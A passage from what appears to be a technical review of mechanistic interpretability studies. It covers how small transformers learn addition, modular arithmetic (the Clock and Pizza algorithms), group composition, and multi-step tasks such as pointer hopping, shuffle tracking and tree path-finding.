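The drawback is that the model needs double precision, because an 11-digit total has to fit in one number and the usual 32-bit format holds only about seven decimal digits. The parameter count is low partly because the computer's own arithmetic does the carrying, which doesn't count as a parameter. The author also doubts that training could find the design, because its huge output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

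### What 57 trained weights do

Zarechnev's trained model has one layer, one attention head and two MLP neurons. It also writes the units first. Each token's vector has five entries, two for the digit and three for the position.

Three learned parameters place the ten digits along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. Attention uses only the position entries, and matching digits of the two numbers being added share a position code. A learned rotation of the query shifts attention one step ahead, to the column the model writes next. According to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the slightly larger predecessor, the head splits its attention about equally between the two digits. The height of the average of their two points on the arc then encodes the digits' sum. The two MLP neurons together detect whether a column produces a carry. The model compares the result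 with the ten points on the arc and writes the digit that matches best.

Like the five-parameter model, this design puts digits on a circle, finds columns by position, averages the pair, and uses a threshold for the carry. *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, by Arch222, describes a similar 22-parameter hand-set model, in which attention fetches the current and previous columns and an MLP applies thresholds. The trained arc covers only 69 degrees, though, so 10 doesn't land on 0 as it would on a full circle, and the MLP presumably has to handle the wrap as well. Zarechnev found that a single MLP neuron was not enough.

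It is less clear how the trained model handles long carry chains. Zarechnev says both that a one-layer model can't pass carries through its written digits, and so has to work them out from the input, and that the 57-parameter model does. The second account seems more likely for this model, since the previous answer digit is available whenever it writes the next one. A model that used only the current and previous input pairs would miss every carry that arrives through a pair summing to 9, and would get about 35% of random sums wrong. Blocking attention to the written digits would show which account is right.

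### Getting training to succeed

People and an AI system designed the trained model's structure, and training set the values of its 57 parameters. Zarechnev, working with Claude, started from another contestant's 242-parameter model and shrank it in twelve steps. Several steps began with a regularity in the trained weights. For example, when one row of a matrix came out close to zero, they removed it and trained again.

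These steps couldn't be planned in advance, because a restriction that failed at one size often worked at another. Sharing one set of normalization weights across the model cut accuracy to 61.5% when the vectors had six entries, but did not lower it when they had five.

Even with a suitable structure, most early runs failed. At 75 parameters, the model learned to add with about one in ten random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. The successful runs grokked after tens of thousands of steps in which they got many digits right but almost no complete answers.

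Zarechnev attributes the failures largely to the shortage of long carry chains in random data. To fix this, Zarechnev made 80% of the early training examples heavy in carries, then phased them out on a fixed schedule, between steps 15,000 and 45,000 for the smaller models. An earlier version removed these examples whenever accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, accuracy rose again, and the cycle kept repeating.

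Zarechnev reports that the share of successful seeds rose from about 10% to 100% with the new curriculum, but the 100% is three seeds out of three, at 74 parameters. Even if only half of all seeds worked, three successes in a row would happen one time in eight. The improvement over 10% is probably real, but the old and new runs also differed by one parameter and in how the examples were phased out, so we can't say how much the extra carries contributed. Zarechnev's code repository, evindor's *MicroAdder*, lists one working seed each for the 57- and 67-parameter models, so we don't know how often training succeeds at 57 parameters.

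### Ordinary trained models

In all these tiny models, every column uses the same few weights. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer of more usual design that only does addition. The model splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer, and the streams don't all follow the same procedure. A circuit like this probably grows with the number of digits, whereas the five-parameter model uses one mechanism for every column.

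Quirke and Barez's model writes the leading digit first, so it has to work out the carries before it writes any digits. It does well on most sums but has a high loss in one rare case, where a carry has to pass through several 9s, as in the example above.

A network can handle such chains in parallel by sorting the columns into those that produce a carry, those that stop one, and those that pass one on. Two neighbouring columns form a block that is also one of these three kinds. If the left column passes carries on, the block behaves like the right column, and otherwise it behaves like the left one. A network can therefore merge columns, and then blocks, in pairs, as with the cup shuffles. Quirke and Barez, in later work with Clement Neo, found a three-way classification of this sort in models with more than one layer, which add correctly even when the carry chains are long.

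### What the gap measures

Zarechnev attributes the gap between hand-set and trained models to not knowing the solution in advance, and put the ratio at 1.43, based on 57 trained parameters and a hand-set "floor" of 36 to 40. That floor has since fallen to 5, which raises the ratio to more than 11 for the same trained model. Both records apply only to numbers of up to ten digits. By design, Arch222's weights don't support longer numbers, and the 11-token cycle limits the five-parameter model to the same length.

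The ratio is therefore not fixed, but most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of finding small solutions through training. The hand-set models prove that a one-layer transformer can represent 10-digit addition with far fewer than 57 parameters, so a lack of expressive power can't explain why trained models need more. The record for trained models has also fallen mainly because people found better structures and training methods. Early contestants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but trained models with less than a tenth of that number now add perfectly, so the drop was not a limit of the architecture.

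Ziming Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, found a similar gap in an architecture that replaces attention with short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring tokens). In theory, about ten parameters should be enough, but the network that learned the task had 181. Liu attributes the gap to the difficulty of learning weights in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, and to neurons that get stuck at zero early in training.

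A cleaner measurement would hold the structure fixed and train the five-parameter model from random starting values. Training would probably fail often. The model's attention and carry gate are so sharp that small changes to most of the weights hardly affect the output, so most gradients are too small to guide training well. Extra parameters may therefore help during training, even if the finished adder could work without them.

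## Reverse engineering of models trained on modular arithmetic

The structure of the tiny adders came largely from their designers. To study modular addition, researchers usually train an ordinary network with far more weights than the task needs, and then reverse engineer it.

Modular addition computes a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 mod 7. There are no carries, and each number is a single token. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 input pairs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them.

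### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the sums mod 113. The network memorized these and later generalized to the rest (grokking). It represents each number as a point on each of several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so with k = 14 each number lies 14/113 of a turn beyond the last.

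The network then adds the angles.

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the pairs into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score each candidate answer c with cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

To compute a + b mod p, the network gives each candidate answer c a logit (its score before the softmax) that is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over a few frequencies k. The logit is highest when c is the right answer, because going past p only adds whole turns. For 5 + 4 mod 7 with k = 1, the angles for 5 and 4 add up to 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the Clock algorithm.

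The second step is the hard one because it requires multiplication. Attention can multiply, since a head's output is an attention weight times a value and both can depend on the input. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four heads multiply this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel, so together they only amplify the embeddings. The network has five key frequencies, so the MLP presumably computes the products for the other three.

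The evidence for the algorithm is strong. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The map from neurons to logits uses only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, while removing any one key frequency raised the loss sharply.

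### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59, fixing the attention weights so that each head could only average the two inputs, not multiply them. These networks still reached perfect accuracy.

The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The direction of this point gives half the angle we want, up to a sign, since the first factor may be negative. The MLP therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Two neurons can produce an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The score for c at frequency k is then

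|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

The extra factor makes each frequency unreliable for some pairs of inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre even though the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is an odd prime, but for p = 59 the factor still drops to 0.027 for the worst pairs. These pairs have different values of a − b for each frequency, so other frequencies can compensate when one is weak. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With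 three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a network they classified as Clock.

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention weights continuously between fixed and fully learned. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. They suggest this is because extra width makes the MLP more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number at any width.

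### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, the Clock algorithm works with one frequency, but when p is large, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores almost as well as the right one. With k = 1, the gap between them is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is about 0.38 for p = 7 but only 0.0015 for p = 113. Changing k doesn't widen the gap when p is prime, because it only changes which wrong answer scores highest. One circle was enough for the five-parameter adder partly because it had to distinguish only ten digits, which gives a gap of 0.19.

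A second frequency usually gives a low score to the wrong answer that the first frequency scores highest. In Nanda and colleagues' network, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to the answer that is off by 8, while frequency 35 gives it −0.990. The table adds the network's five frequencies one at a time, with equal weights.

| Frequencies | Gap between right answer and runner-up | Runner-up is off by |
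|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 8 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 | 48 |
| 14, 35, 52, 41 | 1.10 | 39 |
| 14, 35, 52, 41, 42 | 2.41 | 16 |

To make the right answer 1,000 times as likely as the runner-up, the network needs a gap of 6.9 between their logits. A network with only frequency 14 would have to scale its scores up about 4,500 times to reach that gap, whereas a factor of 3 is enough with all five frequencies. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which strongly discourages the single-frequency solution. If a network used all 56 frequencies available for p = 113, every wrong answer would get the same score and the gap would be 56.5 before any scaling.

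### How many frequencies trained models use

Most transformers trained on modular addition use three to five frequencies. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained 151 transformers with fixed attention from different random seeds, and most fell in this range. By contrast, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained plain MLPs with one hidden layer, 512 neurons and no trained embedding, and these used every available frequency.

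| Network | p | Frequencies used | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 5 runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 53 | 3–4 | 26 |
| One-layer transformer, 5 runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 109 | 4–5 | 54 |
| One-layer transformer, 5 runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 3–5 | 56 |
| Two-layer transformer, 5 runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 3–5 | 56 |
| One-layer transformer with dropout, 6 runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 5–9 | 56 |
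| Fixed-attention transformer, 151 runs (Yip and colleagues) | 59 | mostly 3–5 | 29 |
| MLP without a trained embedding (He and colleagues) | 23 | 11 | 11 |

The number of frequencies a network uses depends on training as well as on the task. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which probably rewards redundancy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two learning rules on sums mod 31 and finds that one spreads the computation over more frequencies, although networks trained with either rule use the same trigonometric method.

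The best evidence on scaling comes from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They trained MLPs, transformers with fixed attention and transformers with learned attention on moduli that span several orders of magnitude and include primes, powers of two and highly composite numbers. In all three architectures, a logarithmic function of the modulus fits the number of frequencies very well.

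They also prove that a logarithmic number is enough. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random and weights them equally. For a modulus n, the gap exceeds δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The chance that a particular wrong answer scores nearly as high as the correct one falls exponentially with the number of frequencies m, while the number of wrong answers grows only linearly with the modulus n. For n = 113, four random frequencies give a gap above 0.4 with probability at least 1/2. For a modulus a thousand times larger, ten random frequencies give a gap above 1 with probability at least 1/2. Treating the frequencies as random is reasonable because Yip and colleagues found them spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

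A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of frequencies. Dividing each frequency's circle into quarters gives 64 combinations for three circles, so at least two of the 113 numbers must share a combination. The difference d between those two is less than a quarter turn on every circle, so the wrong answer a + b + d gets a positive score at all three frequencies. A network needs at least log₄ p frequencies to avoid this for every wrong answer, or four for p = 113. This theoretical minimum applies only to networks that add cosines and need a comfortable margin, but trained transformers come close to it.

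McCracken and colleagues found that plain MLPs use all n/2 frequencies, but adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They don't know why. Using every frequency isn't necessarily wasteful, since it gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers in tests by He and colleagues with a fixed number of neurons.

### The MLP as numerical integration

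A few frequencies may occupy hundreds of neurons. Yip and colleagues explain why, in networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, which shifts its wave around the circle. Its input is proportional to

cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

and its weight to the logit for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Leaving aside the size of the first factor, the neurons at one frequency add up terms of the form ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum approximates an integral over φ, and that integral equals ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)). Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. What a single neuron contributes is mostly noise, but the noise cancels when the phases go all the way round.

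In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sums differ from the integrals by 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Those 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the error was below 10% in 82% of the combinations. This account also allows a proof of what the MLP computes that is much shorter than checking every input.

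*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a plain MLP. If the neurons' phases for a and b are independent and random, and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches one as the number of neurons grows.

He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with odd functions such as x or x³. This fits the angle-doubling account, in which the sign of the input must not matter. With the square, He and colleagues can work out the whole output. It has a peak at the right answer and false peaks half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. The false peaks come from the Pizza factor and remain even when every frequency is present.

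The integral suggests that one frequency needs very few neurons. Seven neurons with evenly spaced phases would bring the error down to about 3%. Yip and colleagues' network has more than 100 neurons at frequency 12, but its error is 5% because the neurons' phases and weights are somewhat uneven. Weight decay doesn't remove the surplus, because splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies and dividing each copy's weights by √2 changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights. A pruned circuit could therefore probably be much smaller.

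### One algorithm or two

The distinction between Clock and Pizza has become less clear since 2023, because a network with Pizza parts can produce Clock outputs. Zhong and colleagues told the two apart partly by whether the logits depend on a − b. But Yip and colleagues found that the logits of a fixed-attention network, which should be a pure Pizza, fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most neurons in the network also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave contributes most to the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the main wave contributes little.

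In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons in a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. When the neurons are grouped by frequency, the inputs to a group form the same flat disc in both networks, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The pattern held across hundreds of new networks trained on sums mod 59 (703 for each architecture according to the appendix, 703 in total according to the main text). Networks with learned attention had almost the same distribution of phases as those with fixed attention. An MLP that receives a and b separately produced a doughnut shape in four dimensions, of which the disc is a projection.

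Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Clock circuit doesn't occur naturally in practice. Their theorem rules out the Clock by assuming that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. The assumption fits their networks well, but Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do compute such products. It seems more likely that the MLP does most of the computation in both kinds of network and that learned attention sometimes helps.

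McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers both, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number mod n is determined by its remainders on division by the factors of n, provided that n is the product of those factors and no two of them share a divisor greater than 1. For example, if c leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, then c = 10 mod 91. A network could compute each remainder separately and pick the only answer consistent with all of them.

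When the modulus n is 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it depends only on the remainder mod 6. When n is 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency repeats roughly every 6 numbers, so a neuron responds to a number and, a little less strongly, to those 6 and 12 away. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and a few frequencies together narrow it to a single number.

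In tests on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, simple waves closely fit the first-layer neurons in every architecture. In MLPs, the fitted waves could replace the neurons at every depth without loss of accuracy. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. With n = 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact remainders.

The result for n = 66 is the best evidence for the remainder account because the general wave description doesn't predict it. The other evidence is weaker because an approximate coset can be a stretch of any length around the circle, and any neuron that follows a wave and passes on only positive values will respond to such a stretch. Even for n = 66, networks often learned just one frequency that gives exact remainders, along with others that don't. The account therefore helps explain why about log n frequencies suffice,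 but it explains little about how the weights do the calculation.

### Other operations

The circuit a model needs depends on the operation. A one-layer network with fixed, equal attention receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so it gives the same output for a − b and b − a. To compute subtraction, it needs some way to treat the two inputs differently.

A single layer needs more neurons to compute longer sums. The formula for the cosine of m added angles contains 2^(m−1) products of m factors. The standard identity for computing each product exactly uses 2^(m−1) neurons that raise their input to the power m. This construction therefore takes 4 neurons per cosine for two inputs, 16 for three and 64 for four. With more layers, a network could instead add the numbers in pairs, as in the doubling trick for shuffles.

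Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is equivalent to adding exponents. Mod 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so we can multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³ by adding the exponents to get 3⁵ = 5. A network can therefore use the Clock algorithm on the exponents, with the circle divided into p − 1 steps. A single wave in the exponent has equal strength at every nonzero frequency when the numbers are ordered by size, so the circuit looks spread out unless the analysis orders them by exponent.

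Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock algorithm to groups, sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations or the shuffles of five cups. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. In their account, the embedding looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), the MLP multiplies them, and the output scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For rotations of a circle, ρ is a two-by-two rotation matrix and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the Clock score.

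Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with 128 neurons that combines permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. The network uses two representations. One is a single number, +1 or −1, that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and it uses seven neurons. The other represents permutations as four-by-four matrices and uses 119 neurons. The remaining two neurons are never active. The embeddings occupy only 17 of 120 dimensions. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the product of the four-by-four matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

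According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that share a property. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles into five cosets of 24 by where they send the first cup. If one shuffle sends this cup to place 3 and the next sends the cup in place 3 to place 5, the combined shuffle must be one of the 24 that send the first cup to place 5. A few such checks, none of which requires a matrix product, leave only one answer.

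Much of the evidence fits both the matrix account and the coset account. The facts "this shuffle sends cup i to place j" span the same 16 directions as the entries of the four-by-four matrices, apart from a constant, so coset detectors would also produce embeddings that occupy those directions. The accounts differ in how the MLP gets from the inputs to the result, which is the weakest part of the matrix account. The matrix product explains only 11% of the variance in the 119 neurons, while the two inputs explain 77% and neither explains the remaining 12%. Chughtai and colleagues show that the network depends on the product, but not that it multiplies matrices to compute it. Cosets may offer a more concrete description of that step.

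### How far the solutions are universal

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that networks trained on similar tasks follow the same principles, from strong universality, the claim that they contain the same features and circuits. They find good support for the weak claim across seven mathematical groups and two architectures, and evidence against the strong one.

For modular addition, some of the variation between seeds is trivial. In Nanda and colleagues' five runs mod 113, the networks learned five different sets of frequencies. But multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor mod a prime preserves sums and can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency is better than another and the choice is arbitrary. Permutations of five objects have no such symmetry between representations of different sizes. Across 50 seeds, networks trained on them most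 often learned two representations, but sometimes more, and not always the same ones, so the circuits really do differ in both structure and size.

The single-frequency neuron is probably the most universal feature. Besides the networks above, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that all 1,024 neurons are single-frequency in a network trained on pairs of remainders mod 3 and mod 5, and that they are spread evenly over all possible frequencies.

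Circular embeddings appear less consistently. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes a two-dimensional circle as a robust regularity across studies and cites theirs as one of them. Zhong and colleagues' criterion is strict, since it requires each of the four main directions of the embedding to follow an almost pure wave. Some of the networks that failed had embeddings resembling Lissajous figures, the curves that waves of different frequencies trace together, so they may still compute with waves. Others had embeddings that lay roughly along a line, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms behind these.

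## Experiments that vary the number of steps a task needs

A larger modulus makes a modular-addition circuit use more frequencies, but the task still takes a single step. To test whether circuits get deeper when a task needs more steps, researchers vary the number of pointers to follow, permutations to combine, or edges to look ahead in a graph. Circuits do get deeper, but often by only about one layer each time the number of steps doubles. In some settings, though, each layer handles only one step, and models use shortcuts when the task needs more steps than they can compute. These are the depths of trained models, so they can exceed the theoretical minimum.

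### Following pointers

Sanford and colleagues tested their k-hop theorem on trained transformers. Each input was a random string over four letters, about 100 tokens long, with a number k between 0 and 16 at the front. The model had to give the k-hop answer at every position, and the same model learned all the hop counts. The models had two to six layers, four heads per layer, a width of 128, and 0.4 to 1.2 million parameters.

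| Layers | Most hops with a small error, trained model | Most hops the hand-built construction can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 (the most tested) | 31 |

Each added layer roughly doubles the number of hops the trained model can handle. Sanford and colleagues take this as agreement with their theorem, and the two do agree when the number of hops is a power of two. Between powers of two, their construction does better than the trained model. For example, the construction handles three hops with three layers, while the trained three-layer model keeps its error below 1% only for one and two hops, after which the error rises quickly. The trained model may not have learned the extra pointer that the construction uses for leftover hops.

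The attention patterns resemble those of the doubling circuit, in which the heads in layers 2 to 6 attend to positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. In a trained six-layer model working on 16 hops, Sanford and colleagues found a previous-token head in layer 1, followed by heads whose attention closely matched 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops. They saw this on a single input, but scores averaged over ten inputs showed a similar pattern. They also examined a four-layer model, which gets 61% of the tokens wrong at 16 hops. One of its heads in layer 2 still attends to the position one hop away, but no later head clearly matches any number of hops.

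This evidence is only correlational, because Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns and did not ablate the heads. The circuit also changes with k, the number of hops specified in the input. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model attends to positions 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away, depending on k.

Width can partly replace depth. When Sanford and colleagues doubled both the width and the number of heads, a model did about as well as a narrower one with an extra layer. But doubling the width of the narrow five-layer model adds about 3 million parameters, while a sixth layer adds only about 200,000. The amount of width needed to replace a layer may be different for long inputs. Even the narrow models in these experiments have more dimensions than the input has tokens, and the theorem's argument for depth doesn't apply to networks that wide.

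With little data, the same kind of model can learn a circuit that takes one hop per layer. Most models trained on a fixed set of 1,000 strings overfitted, but a six-layer model did much better at three hops than a four-layer one. In the six-layer model, heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each appear to take a single hop. The four-layer model has only two layers that do this, and it did fairly well at two hops but poorly at three. With 3,000 strings, the results were nearly as good as with unlimited data.

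Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions that take two, three or four hops, without writing any intermediate steps. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

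Three hop counts are too few to distinguish linear from logarithmic growth in depth, but Yao and colleagues also argue theoretically that the extra depth is necessary. The conflict with the k-hop results probably arises because the links are in different places. In the k-hop task, the input contains every link, so pointer doubling works. When the links are facts stored in the weights, no position in the input represents the intermediate facts, so the model needs the result of each lookup before it can do the next.

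### Combining shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models, mainly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on the cup-shuffling task, using sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to output the current arrangement after every shuffle, so each sequence contained problems of every length from 1 to 100.

They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use and predicted the results each would give in two kinds of test. In the patching test, they changed the first shuffle, which changed the final answer, and then restored the original activations at the first t positions of one layer. If the original answer came back, those positions still held the information about the first shuffle at that layer. In the probing test, they trained a linear classifier to read the current arrangement, or its parity, from the activations.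 An arrangement's parity is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach.

| Algorithm | Method | How many positions the patch must cover | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | adds one shuffle per layer, from left to right | one more with each layer | arrangements for sequences one shuffle longer with each layer |
| Parallel | combines all shuffles within a fixed number of layers | the whole sequence, after a fixed layer | every arrangement, after a fixed layer |
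| Associative | merges neighbouring blocks of shuffles | twice as many with each layer | arrangements for sequences twice as long with each layer |
| Parity-associative | computes the parity in parallel and the rest by merging blocks | a mixture of the parallel and associative patterns | parity early on, arrangements as in the associative algorithm |

The associative algorithm applies the doubling trick to shuffles. Each round doubles the number of shuffles combined into one, so eight shuffles take three rounds. We can write each shuffle of three cups as its effect on ABC. BAC swaps the first two cups, ACB swaps the last two, CAB moves the last cup to the front, and BCA moves the first cup to the end.

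| Round | Combined shuffles |
|---|---|
| Input | BAC, CAB, ACB, BAC, CAB, CAB, BAC, ACB |
| 1 | CBA (shuffles 1–2), CAB (3–4), BCA (5–6), BCA (7–8) |
| 2 | ACB (1–4), CAB (5–8) |
| 3 | BAC (1–8) |

For example, the first shuffle turns ABC into BAC, and the second moves the last cup to the front, giving CBA. In round 3, the first half gives ACB, and the second half again moves the last cup to the front, so the final arrangement is BAC. Applying the eight shuffles one at a time gives the same result.

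In a transformer, the eighth position would fetch a block from one position back in the first round, two back in the second and four back in the third. The other positions would do the same, so after three layers each of the eight positions would hold its own answer. A hundred shuffles take seven rounds, which fit into 12 layers. The sequential algorithm could handle only about a dozen shuffles in 12 layers.

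The trained models fell into two main groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Patching and probing always placed a model in the same group. In associative models, the strongest attention links form a rough tree that reaches further back in each layer. Li and colleagues caution that a model could show these signatures without running exactly the corresponding algorithm.

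The trained circuits showed no sign of the parallel algorithm, even for three cups, where a constant-depth circuit exists. Every shuffle of three cups is a rotation, with or without a swap. A circuit can track the swaps by parity and the rotations by counting modulo 3, both of which take constant depth. The minimum depth therefore stops growing with the number of shuffles, but the depth of the trained circuits keeps growing. Training put little pressure on the model to use a shallower circuit, since it already had enough layers for merging.

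### The parity shortcut

In the parity-associative models, some early-layer heads attend mainly to the odd shuffles, which allows the model to count them. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model. The parity rules out half of the arrangements, leaving three of the six for three objects, and probes on the early layers give the right arrangement a probability of about one third. The model still has to merge blocks to choose among the remaining three, so the shortcut adds parts to the circuit without making it shallower.

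Both associative and parity-associative models are almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then fail abruptly. The associative models usually generalize better. Parity-associative models start getting the arrangement wrong at shorter lengths than the parity. Li and colleagues also trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that they lengthened in stages. All five mastered 25 shuffles, but only the two that had learned the associative algorithm could then handle 50 without further training. The other three had learned the parity-associative algorithm.

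The algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, since reordering the training data alone can change it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

An intermediate training task can determine which algorithm a model learns. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict parity, the models went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. They also took models with random starting weights and first trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents, where a few shuffles were much more common than the rest. These models always learned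 the associative algorithm. Training on uniformly random shuffles had no such effect, so the statistics of the documents seem to matter, though it isn't clear why they favour this algorithm.

### Climbing a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to find paths in trees, whose circuit takes one step per layer. Each prompt lists the edges of a binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by a target leaf and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the target. The model has six layers with one head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

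The model works backwards from the target. The head in layer 1 copies each edge's parent node to the position of its child, and copies the target to the last position. In each later layer, the head attends to the edge that leads into the current node and copies its parent. If the target is G and the tree contains the edges A→B, B→C and C→G, layer 2 finds C, layer 3 finds B and layer 4 finds A. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so a six-layer model can climb five.

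Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where the hypothesis predicts the same value. If the head in layer 4 finds the node three edges above the target, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well after these replacements. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns that match the hypothesis, because it tests whether later layers use the information as predicted.

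On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer fit the description, and the model uses two other mechanisms.

One method is to climb from several nodes at once. The model uses some positions near the end of the edge list that it no longer needs, such as commas or nodes whose information it has already copied elsewhere, as working memory. It climbs from a different node at each of these positions before the prompt names the target. If it has climbed from G to B at the last position, and from B through E to A at one of these earlier positions, it can join the two pieces and rise several levels at once. Swapping in activations from another tree at these earlier positions had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four edges and very little for paths of five, but it changed predictions considerably for longer paths.

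The other mechanism is a guess that ignores where the target is. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves. This guess is often right on long paths, because the next node is usually not a leaf and a 16-node tree with a long path has few other branches.

The high accuracy is compatible with a circuit that climbs only five edges. Each node the model writes brings it closer to the target, so only the early moves on long paths are beyond the circuit's range. Even on those moves, the model has a choice to make only at nodes where the tree branches.

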